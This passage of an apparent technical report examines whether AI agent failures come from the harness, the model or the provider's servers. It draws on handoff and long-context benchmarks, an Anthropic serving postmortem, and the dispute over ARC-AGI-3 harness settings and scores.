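The successor without a log or notes usually reached the same outcome, but it repeated much of the investigation. Notes saved most of the work that the full log saved, and they were much shorter. The benefit depended on the model. The full log raised the solve rate of Devstral, another small model, from 34.3% to 49.2%.

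In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 739 artificial tasks that another agent had left unfinished. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 44.7% of tasks when given the latest part of the transcript, in 52.1% when given a structured record of the same length, and in only 57.9% when given the full history. Better handoffs can therefore prevent some failures, but many of the rest are model limits. The scoring was strict, because a task could have up to 17 requirements and missing one counted as failure. With the full history, GPT-5.4 met about 95% of the requirements on average.

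### A chain of eight agents

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of handoff loss. Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. One has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the agent must discover which settings and sequence of presses lead to the goal. Each attempt, or life, starts from a different arrangement, so a successor needs the rules and can't just copy the previous moves.

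In the basic chain, eight agents each played one life and passed on a note of at most 300 characters, based on the previous note and their own life. Liu compared this with one agent that played all eight lives and kept its whole history, and with two chains that preserved more information. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average score in the last four lives, on the ten worlds where the basic chain lost most.

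| How information passed between lives | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Note written from the full record of all lives so far | 3.47 |
| Full record passed to each new agent | 4.29 |
| One agent with its whole history | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as the agent that had played every life, so changing agents did not itself cause the loss. Letting the writer see the full record recovered 70% of the loss, even though the next agent still received only 300 characters. The same change recovered 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Liu chose these worlds because their losses were large. Across all 56 worlds, Sol scored 3.77 in the basic chain and 4.41 as a single agent. All six models in the study did worse in the basic chain than as a single agent.

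The notes failed mainly because agents never wrote the rules down. A rule stated correctly in one of Sol's notes remained in the next 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. False statements were much rarer than missing rules, making up 6% of the facts in late notes. Some rules took several lives to work out, and each agent had seen only one life. Observations that seemed unimportant to one agent were lost before another could have made sense of them.

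Asking for a differently organised note barely helped, but raising the limit to 1,500 characters increased Sol's score on the difficult worlds from 1.65 to 3.83. Longer notes had room for observations that the writer couldn't yet explain.

Most of Sol's loss on these worlds is therefore a harness fault, because the harness withheld earlier evidence from the agent writing the note. The model was responsible for part of the rest. On 12 worlds, including the ten difficult ones, access to the full record raised the share of rules that Sol's late notes stated correctly from 24% to 47%, but the worlds' designer had fitted all the rules into the same 300 characters.

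## Model limits that look like harness faults

An agent can repeat a failed step even when the harness has given it all the relevant information. In the timeout example, it might propose the longer timeout again although the full record of step 12 is in its context.

### Recall in long contexts

Two benchmarks from OpenAI test how well models use very long contexts. In OpenAI's version of MRCR, the user makes the same request several times during a long artificial conversation, such as for a poem about the same animal, and the model must then reproduce one of the answers, for instance the third. In GraphWalks, the context is filled with the links of a large network, and the model must find the nodes that lie a given number of links from a starting point.

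The MRCR scores below are for conversations with eight identical requests and come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model. The GraphWalks scores come from an Anthropic system card, as reported by the website Agentpedia. Claude Mythos 5 is closely related to Claude Fable 5.

| Benchmark | Model | Shorter contexts | Longer contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
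| MRCR | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| GraphWalks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000 tokens) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| GraphWalks | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

Recall still weakens as conversations get longer, but much less in the newer models. In the longest MRCR conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol missed about a quarter of the questions and GPT-6 Astra missed fewer than one in 25. OpenAI reports each model's best score across reasoning effort settings, so an agent on a lower setting may do worse.

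Simple look-up tests can make a model's recall seem better than it is. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, on contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. It scored at least 99% at every length at finding exact keys or numbers, but on MRCR with four identical requests, its score fell from 91% to 63%. An agent's history often resembles MRCR more than a look-up test. By step 32, the context may contain several runs of the same test with different timeouts, and the model has to match each result to the right setting.

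### Keeping track of changes

*LEAPS* mainly tests other abilities, including state tracking, or working out the current situation from a starting point and a long series of changes. In one task, the model reads a description of 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and a long list of swaps, and must say where the balls on one table end up. In another, it is given a project's original code and a series of edits, and must write out a few lines of the final version.

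Yen and colleagues tested five commercial models that had almost perfect recall even at 512,000 tokens. Their state tracking was already much worse at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
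| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 0.52 |
| Simple guessing | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The scores are in standard deviations, and 0 is the average for 30 models across all lengths up to 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models often did no better than guessing on the cups task and two similar tasks.

Working agents have an easier task than these figures suggest. The researchers told the models not to use code, whereas a coding agent can open a file to check its current contents. But unless someone has written down which explanations the agent has ruled out, the model depends on the history for them.

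Some of the open-weight models failed because they listed every swap one by one and reached their output limit, about 16,000 tokens, before giving an answer. Doubling the limit brought little further improvement. But a harness also sets an output limit, and if that limit is too low, the harness may be what stops the agent partway through its reasoning.

A decline late in a run may also be unrelated to context length. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), nine models had to make repairs that depended on one another. Their scores fell as the number of dependent repairs grew, even among runs with similar context lengths, and kept falling after the contexts had almost stopped growing. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder. Models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6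 did well on many easy versions, but their scores collapsed on the hard ones.

### Position and similar material

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions best when the relevant document came at the beginning or end of the context, and worst when it came in the middle, an effect researchers named "lost in the middle". One explanation, reviewed in *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026), is that the attention mechanism, which determines how much each token influences the output, gives too much weight to tokens at either end, whatever they contain.

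Recent models show much less of this effect in the original kind of test. For *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents at a time and moved the relevant one between five positions, using 500 questions in each language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. Gaps of two or three points could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4's gap was wider in Arabic, at 6.2 points. Li and colleagues also report that position barely affects models that reason at length before answering.

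The effect still appears in some tasks. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 became less accurate as contexts grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and were least accurate when the evidence was near the middle. In *MGAL* (2026), however, most models were best at filling in a missing sentence when it came from the middle. The researchers suspect this is because middle sentences are easier to match by names and other surface clues, not because the models understand them better. A harness developer therefore can't assume that one position is always safest.

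The surrounding material can matter more than the position. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem either at the end or in the middle of a long context. When the rest of the context was other problems with worked solutions, three of the four newest models did about equally well in both positions, even at 64,000 tokens. The fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32 points.

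When the other problems had no solutions, all four models did worse if the problem they had to solve was in the middle of the prompt, even at 8,000 tokens. The table shows the share of correct answers at that length, with 50 problems in each cell.

| Model | At the end | In the middle | Twice in the middle | In the middle and at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |
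| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 86% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 84% | 98% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 68% | 100% |

The models could solve the problems, so the difficulty was picking out the right one. When the requested problem was in the middle, 76% of the wrong answers from five older models matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. A list of unanswered problems is an unusually confusing context, but an agent can face something similar when the user's current request is surrounded by earlier requests and abandoned plans.

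Adding a second copy at the end almost eliminated the failures, although the first copy was in the context all along. A harness that repeated the user's request at the end of every prompt would probably have the same effect.

### Early mistakes, lost goals and poor notes

A model can also fail because it keeps relying on something false. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) calls it "context poisoning" when an error enters the context and the model can't get past it. His example is Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon. In the original *Pokémon Red*, the player gets past a guard by giving him lemonade, but in the 2004 remake the guard wants tea. Gemini became convinced it needed the tea and, according to Google's technical report, spent "many, many hours" trying to find it or hand it over.

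Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, and a single anecdote doesn't show how common the problem is or rule out that the harness contributed to it. A summary that kept the goal "find the tea" but left out the failed searches would have made the mistake harder to correct.

OpenAI says its models before GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated a message sent mid-task as a new goal and lost track of the original request. A user would naturally suspect that the harness had deleted it. OpenAI considers Astra better at keeping track of the original request, but has not published measurements of the improvement.

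A model's poor judgement about what to write down or look up is harder to distinguish from a harness fault, because the harness provides the notes and search tools and the model decides when to use them. In the chemistry experiment described earlier, giving the model the simulator's report prevented some failures, but a model that chose to open the report would have avoided them too.

Models are starting to manage more of their own memory. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows, instead of relying on repeated summaries. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 improves its work by using its own notes, which suggests newer models are better at using them.

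### When a better harness makes up for a weak model

The harness didn't necessarily cause a failure just because changing the harness fixes it, since a good harness can also compensate for a weak model.

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* shows how large this effect can be. The researchers took three small models and seven routine business tasks, such as auditing attendance records and testing websites. For each combination, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the records of failed runs and rewrote the harness, trying out its changes on practice tasks. The researchers then tested the best version on tasks it hadn't seen. These are the average success rates:

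| Model | Generic harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 31.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 26.9% | 74.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | Not tested |

Gemma gained almost 49 points without any change to its weights. But Gemini had scored 89.7% in the same generic harness, so that harness was mostly adequate for a strong model. Much of Gemma's low score was therefore due to its own limits.

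One task was to process a company's equipment requests and keep every department within its budget. With the adapted harness, Gemma's success rate rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly above Gemini's 97.3%. The harness gave Gemma a step-by-step plan and fewer tools. It also blocked any message Gemma had already sent to the same person and prompted it to move on.

An agent that sends the same message twice seems to have forgotten the first one. The check stops the repetition, but it doesn't restore any lost information, so its success says nothing about whether information was missing. The same reasoning applies to the timeout example:

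| Change to the harness | Was the record of step 12 already in the context? | What it means if the agent stops repeating itself |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the record word for word | No | Harness fault |
| Copy the record to the end of the context | Yes | Model limit, and the harness now compensates |
| Block a second attempt at the same edit | Yes | Model limit, and the harness now compensates |
| Block a second attempt at the same edit | No | Unclear, because blocking the edit would work in either case |

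Many real harness changes do several of these things at once. On a task of finding anomalies in sensor data, a new harness raised Gemma's score from 5.0% to 99.4%. It added a simpler database tool so the model wouldn't struggle with long results, cut more than 40 tools to seven, and told the model how the database tables were named, which the generic harness had not done. Gemini scored 98.9% without this help, so a capable model could evidently find the names or work them out. The experiment doesn't show how much of Gemma's gain came from each change.

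A harness can't make up for every weakness. Ministral scored 0.0% on two tasks in both harnesses. With the adapted harnesses, average accuracy also fell from 89.1% to 68.0% when the researchers increased the variety within two of the tasks.

Other harnesses compensate by giving the model less to handle at once. The system in *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) has a model copy supporting quotations from web pages. The model wrongly spliced text together in 6 of every 100 quotations when it had to report one fact per call, and in 15 of every 100 when it had to report four to seven. The system therefore gives each call one narrow job and uses ordinary software to check every quotation against the page.

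*You don't need long context* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole runs by compacting so often that the context stays short. Frontier models lost little or no accuracy with this method on a wide range of long tasks. On long programming tasks, their performance didn't collapse even when the harness allowed only one action per context. Such a harness largely avoids the weaknesses of long contexts, but it depends on each compaction keeping what the agent needs.

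If a better model fixes a failure, the harness may still have caused it, because the new model may be better at working around harness faults. For example, the agent that diagnosed Linux faults from truncated results sometimes found the missing cause in other tables.

Tools and instructions that compensate for one model's limits may also be useless or harmful for the next model. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled with *Pokémon FireRed* even when the harness supplied extra tools, while Fable 5 finished the game using only screenshots. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's warning that instructions written for older models are often too prescriptive for Fable.

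### Faults in the servers that run the model

Some failures come from the provider's servers rather than the harness or the model's weights. The servers route each request to a machine, calculate the probabilities of possible tokens and sample from them. A bug in any of these steps is a serving fault.

In the notation from the first section, y_t ∼ M(· | c_t), a harness fault affects the context c_t and a model limit lies in the model M. With a serving fault, the context and the weights may both be fine, but the output comes from a distorted version of the model:

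y_t ∼ M′(· | c_t)

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming context window of a million tokens. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

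About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The system tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others. One user could have a bad session from beginning to end while a colleague with the same model and harness noticed nothing.

The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Claude might insert Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer or make an obvious syntax error in code.

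The third involved a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens. Anthropic's engineers had known since December 2024 that the servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they had added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in the shortcut. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the server was processing together and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it had also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

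Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation.

The postmortem doesn't mention agents repeating steps or losing their goals. But an agent that receives a few bad outputs may make a mistake and then build on it, which would look to the user much like a harness fault or a model limit.

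Serving faults can also distort the results of a restoration test. Suppose an engineer saves a failed request, adds the missing record the next day and finds that the model now succeeds. The record may have made the difference, or the new request may have reached a healthy server. Running the original and restored versions many times over the same period makes the engineer less likely to confuse the two causes.

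Trying the same model on another provider's platform also helps. At its worst, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, but only 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. If the same model fails with the same context on only one platform, that platform's servers are the likely cause.

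## The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 scores

In 2026, OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation disagreed publicly about the low scores of OpenAI's models on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that measures how efficiently AI systems learn new skills, had read such scores as evidence of weak reasoning. OpenAI argued that the benchmark's harness caused much of the weakness by repeatedly deleting what the models had worked out. ARC Prize later ran one model in two harnesses at every reasoning effort level, so outsiders can check much of the argument against published numbers.

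### The games and the original harness

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 turn-based 2D games that its designers tried to make unlike any existing game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones. At least two members of the public completed each game on their first try.

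Twenty-five of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", which means ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models but doesn't publish them. It reserves the last 55 for a competition.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the model needed compared with people:

S = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median number taken by the people who completed the level. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and ARC Prize limits the extra credit for beating the human median.

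The score squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so relearning lowers it sharply. Suppose people need 20 actions to finish a level. A model that also needs 20, but first repeats 20 experiments it has already done, takes 40 actions and scores 25% instead of 100%.

ARC Prize's official test needed a harness to build each context and trim the history, though ARC Prize originally described it as using no harness because the model had no tools and no advice about the games. ARC Prize instructed the model to win the game and reply with an action, and promised that "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn".

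According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only the moves, the resulting frames and any brief notes in the replies. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

That limit is tight for these games. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 frames fit. The sixth level of one public game, vc33, takes about 50 actions by itself. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that a simple rolling window of frames quickly exhausts a model's context.

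### The analysis of 160 runs

Before OpenAI raised these problems, ARC Prize had tried to explain why GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May 2026, its staff collected 160 replays and reasoning traces from the public games. They wrote out a winning strategy for each game, had Codex and Claude Code compare the traces with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common patterns, which The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presented to a wider audience as faults in the models' thinking.

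Lost information could explain some of these failures better than others:

| Pattern | Example | Could lost information explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees what an action does but doesn't work out the rule | In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by step 4 that one key rotated a container and by step 6 that another dipped it in paint, but never combined the two | Possibly. Six frames fit easily in the history, but the insights may have existed only in the discarded reasoning |
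| The model mistakes the game for a familiar one | GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as the arcade game *Breakout* | Not the first wrong guess, but possibly the failure to rule it out for good |
| The model completes a level without understanding it | In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished level 1 with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then built on that idea in level 2 | Probably not, because the wrong idea survived |

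GPT-5.5's behaviour in ar25, a game about mirrored movement, is the strongest candidate for a harness fault. The model noticed the mirror effect but went back to comparing the game with *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble condensing its observations into a theory. A model that lost its reasoning after each move might behave similarly, because it would have to decide again each time what kind of game it was playing.

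Opus 4.7 had a different problem in the same game. It understood the mirrored movement at step 4 and completed the first level. At step 227 it discovered that it could also move the mirror's axis, but then it started making up rules about punching holes. The frames from step 4 had left the window long before, but truncation can't explain why the model abandoned a discovery it had just made. It might have done so because its reasoning was discarded.

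The traces alone can't settle this, since they may include reasoning the model no longer had. A restoration test would give the model back its reasoning at step 228 and continue the game from there several times, but nobody has published one for these runs.

Two details make the analysis even harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning traces in the scored runs, so ARC Prize analysed separate runs in an "analysis mode" that encouraged the model to describe its thinking. If those descriptions were part of its replies, the harness carried them forward to later turns, and the model lost less of its reasoning in the analysed runs than in the scored ones. OpenAI's account of the harness is also about its own models, and Anthropic's API handles reasoning differently, so Opus 4.7 may have kept more of its reasoning than GPT-5.5 did.

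### OpenAI's two settings

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI published an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it rebuilt the benchmark's harness on its Responses interface. The new harness returned the model's earlier reasoning to it on every call and used compaction instead of truncation. ChatGPT and Codex use both settings.

With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the new settings.

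OpenAI says that the model thought less about each move because it could build on what it had already understood, and that its strategies became more coherent. The drop in output tokens fits this account, since output should have grown if the new settings had simply made the model think harder.

OpenAI says that compaction brought a further improvement after retained reasoning, but it gives a score only for the two changes together. Other experiments give different estimates of how much retained reasoning helps, so there is no reliable way to divide the 25 points between the two changes. OpenAI also gives no margin of error or number of runs, and 25 games is a small sample.

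Many readers knew a different score for GPT-5.6 Sol, the 7.8% that ARC Prize had measured on the semi-private games. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from July, called that score "scandalous" for such a capable model. The settings raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, a nearly threefold increase. Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% would suggest a fivefold increase, but those two scores come from different games.

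The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* similarly compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. Opus 5's score came from the semi-private games, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model was run only at high effort because time was short.

It is also hard to convert a score on one set into a score on the other. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* says they are harder than the semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public set, which is consistent with the paper.

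The experiment also cast doubt on an earlier comparison between companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored almost four times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games, and that ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 may well have reasoned better, since it also completed five public games that no model had beaten. But The Decoder also reports a complaint that ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface, without features that Claude's interface already offered. If that is right, the two models had unequal access to their own earlier work, and some of the gap came from the harness.

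### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran its own comparison of two harnesses on the semi-private games and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries information forward by writing notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing context. For Astra, it preserved the model's hidden reasoning between calls and compacted long histories.

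| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The difference between the columns is too large and consistent to be chance. These measurements, made by the organisation that runs the benchmark, confirm the direction of OpenAI's result.

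Astra's scores varied by 45 points across reasoning effort levels in the Standard harness, but by only about three in the Provider Adapter. This suggests that Astra didn't need much reasoning per move to learn the games, provided it could keep what it had learned. Much of the extra reasoning in the Standard harness probably went into recovering lost conclusions or writing better notes. ARC Prize also found that, on games Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

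The range is also narrow because scores can't exceed 100%. Once the games had become easy for Astra, more reasoning could barely raise its score. Effort still affected the cost, which fell steadily from $23,457 with no reasoning to $17,332 at max effort. On harder games, the scores might again have differed more between effort levels.

In the bottom row, the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 61.5 points even though reasoning effort was set to none, which should have left little or no hidden reasoning to preserve. Compaction, or something else about how the adapter handled the history, therefore probably accounts for a large part of that gain. ARC Prize did not test the features separately either.

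Another odd result is that Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may move that thinking into private reasoning, which the harness discards, without reasoning enough to make up for the loss. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, and with one run at each setting it could partly be chance. Comparing the length and content of Astra's replies at the two settings would be an easy way to test this explanation.

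OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that news reports widely compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the older model had run in the standard harness. Her own publication, The Next Web, made the same comparison.

Her headline, however, overstates the harness's role. In the standard harness at max effort, the score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with Astra. If ARC Prize did not change the harness between the two tests, that increase of about 55 points came from the better model. Moving Astra to the Provider Adapter at the same effort added another 36 points. Astra needed the better harness to score 99.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, with much the same features switched on, had reached only 38.3% on the public games.

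### The case for each harness

OpenAI argues that a test should match the way developers train and use a model. Its models learn to think in private messages that stay in the history, and to continue from a compacted history when they run out of space. A harness that removes both tests the models in conditions they have had little practice with, so the result is a poor guide to how the same model would perform in Codex. OpenAI adds that a harness that dropped reasoning had caused a surprisingly low public score before.

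This argument is strong if the score is meant to predict how well OpenAI's products work, but weaker as a general rule for comparing models. Each company would choose its own features, and outsiders can't inspect encrypted reasoning or a compacted history to see what help the model received. Many developers also use harnesses that lose the model's earlier reasoning, as MiniMax found with M2, so a score measured without that reasoning may be realistic for them.

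ARC Prize wants to compare all models through one simple interface. The Standard harness supplies everything a player needs to solve each game, and the model must decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions.

Astra's replays lend this some support. The model invented a shorthand for its notes, in which "retract10 to2" meant shortening the colour-10 mechanism to length 2. It used the notes to record object positions, the rules it had found and its planned next steps. With these notes it scored 62.7%, so the Standard harness did not make the games impossible. Keeping good notes is also useful outside the benchmark, for instance when an agent has to hand its work to a successor.

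The comparison with people is more awkward for ARC Prize, whose *Official Testing Policy* aims to give people and AI systems the same test. Human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. A model in the original harness lost its reasoning after every move, and the instructions never mentioned this. They said the "entire reply" would be carried forward, which a model whose reasoning is normally retained could easily misunderstand.

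An identical interface can also affect models unequally. When the harness deletes private reasoning, a model that learned to put its conclusions in visible text loses little, while one that learned to keep its replies short loses nearly everything. Using the same edit format for every model likewise favours those that trained on it.

The points Astra gained from getting its dropped information back reflect a harness fault under the restoration test, although compaction makes the test less exact because it returns only a condensed version. A model that took better notes might not have needed that information back. The Standard harness therefore measures two abilities together, learning a game and recording what matters about it. A high score is good evidence of both, but it's impossible to tell from a low score alone which one the model lacked.

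*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in this year's ARC Prize competition that ran the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a more capable harness, Codex's. The agent recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files it could still read when a new context window began. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The system also benefited from further training, and Frieder credits the whole combination, so the result doesn't show how much the files contributed.

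### Which harnesses should count

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, responded to OpenAI's July experiment by ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, The Decoder reports. He accepts general API settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considers it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

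ARC Prize has good reason to exclude custom harnesses, because a harness can produce a high score that doesn't reflect the model's intelligence. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper's other example is less convincing. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at only three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, compared with 0.0% under the official conditions. On BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The paper concludes that a harness's success on games its designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones, but neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers looked at.

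But TR87 was not among the three games the researchers had seen. The harness therefore helped unevenly on unseen games, with a score of 97.1% on TR87 and a failure on BP35. Two games are too few to show how often it would help on others.

The harness also let the model write Python code to search its own earlier actions and observations. This is a general way to recover information that has dropped out of the context, not just a set of instructions for winning. Opus 4.6 could evidently play TR87 with this help, so its 0.0% under the official conditions was a poor measure of its ability. The zero on BP35 could reflect a model limit or another problem that searching the history didn't fix.

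The Duke harness still doesn't count under Chollet's rule, because its designers built it for ARC-AGI-3. But the rule would allow the same kind of search if a company offered it to all its customers. OpenAI has started to do something similar in Codex, where Astra can search its earlier context windows, and planned to make this the default for the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up behind the companies' APIs. Chollet's rule is useful for keeping out tricks aimed at the benchmark, but it depends on who built a feature and why, so whether it allows a given feature can change over time.

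### Reporting both scores

After testing Astra, ARC Prize decided to report results from both harnesses. Its *Official Testing Policy* now defines the two conditions, states that they are used to answer different questions, and requires a clear label on each result. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the same definitions.

The pairs of scores are informative because they can disagree about which model is better. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these results from the foundation's announcement of 4 December:

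| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2%, and the three models are 31 points apart. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by model, gives Fable 97.72%, presumably from the Provider Adapter. In that harness the models are within three points of one another, with GPT-6.2 Astra first. The Provider Adapter scores show that all three can learn these games. Only the Standard harness still separates them, at least in part by how well they preserve what they have learned.

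The list in *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model but omits the harness labels that appear elsewhere. It puts GPT-6.2's 100% in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.78%, so a reader who looks only at that list will attribute the whole increase to the models.

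## Comparing several models across several harnesses

An agent's score depends on both its model and its harness, so a single score can't show which one caused the failures. An agent that solves 12% of its tasks may have a weak model, a harness that loses information, or a model and harness that work badly together. Testing a second model in the same harness shows which model does better there, but the result may be different in another harness. We learn even less from comparing two companies' agents if each has its own model and harness, because both parts change at once.

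A crossed comparison runs every chosen model in every chosen harness on the same tasks. ARC Prize's two reporting conditions are a small example. Larger comparisons show how much the model and the harness each contribute on average, and which combinations do unexpectedly well or badly.

### Model effect, harness effect and interaction

Each score in a crossed comparison splits into four parts:

S_mh = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh

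S_mh is the score of model m in harness h, and μ is the average of all the scores in the table. The model effect α_m is model m's average score minus μ, and the harness effect β_h is harness h's average score minus μ. The interaction γ_mh is what remains of S_mh after subtracting μ, α_m and β_h. It is positive when model m scores higher in harness h than the sum of those three terms.

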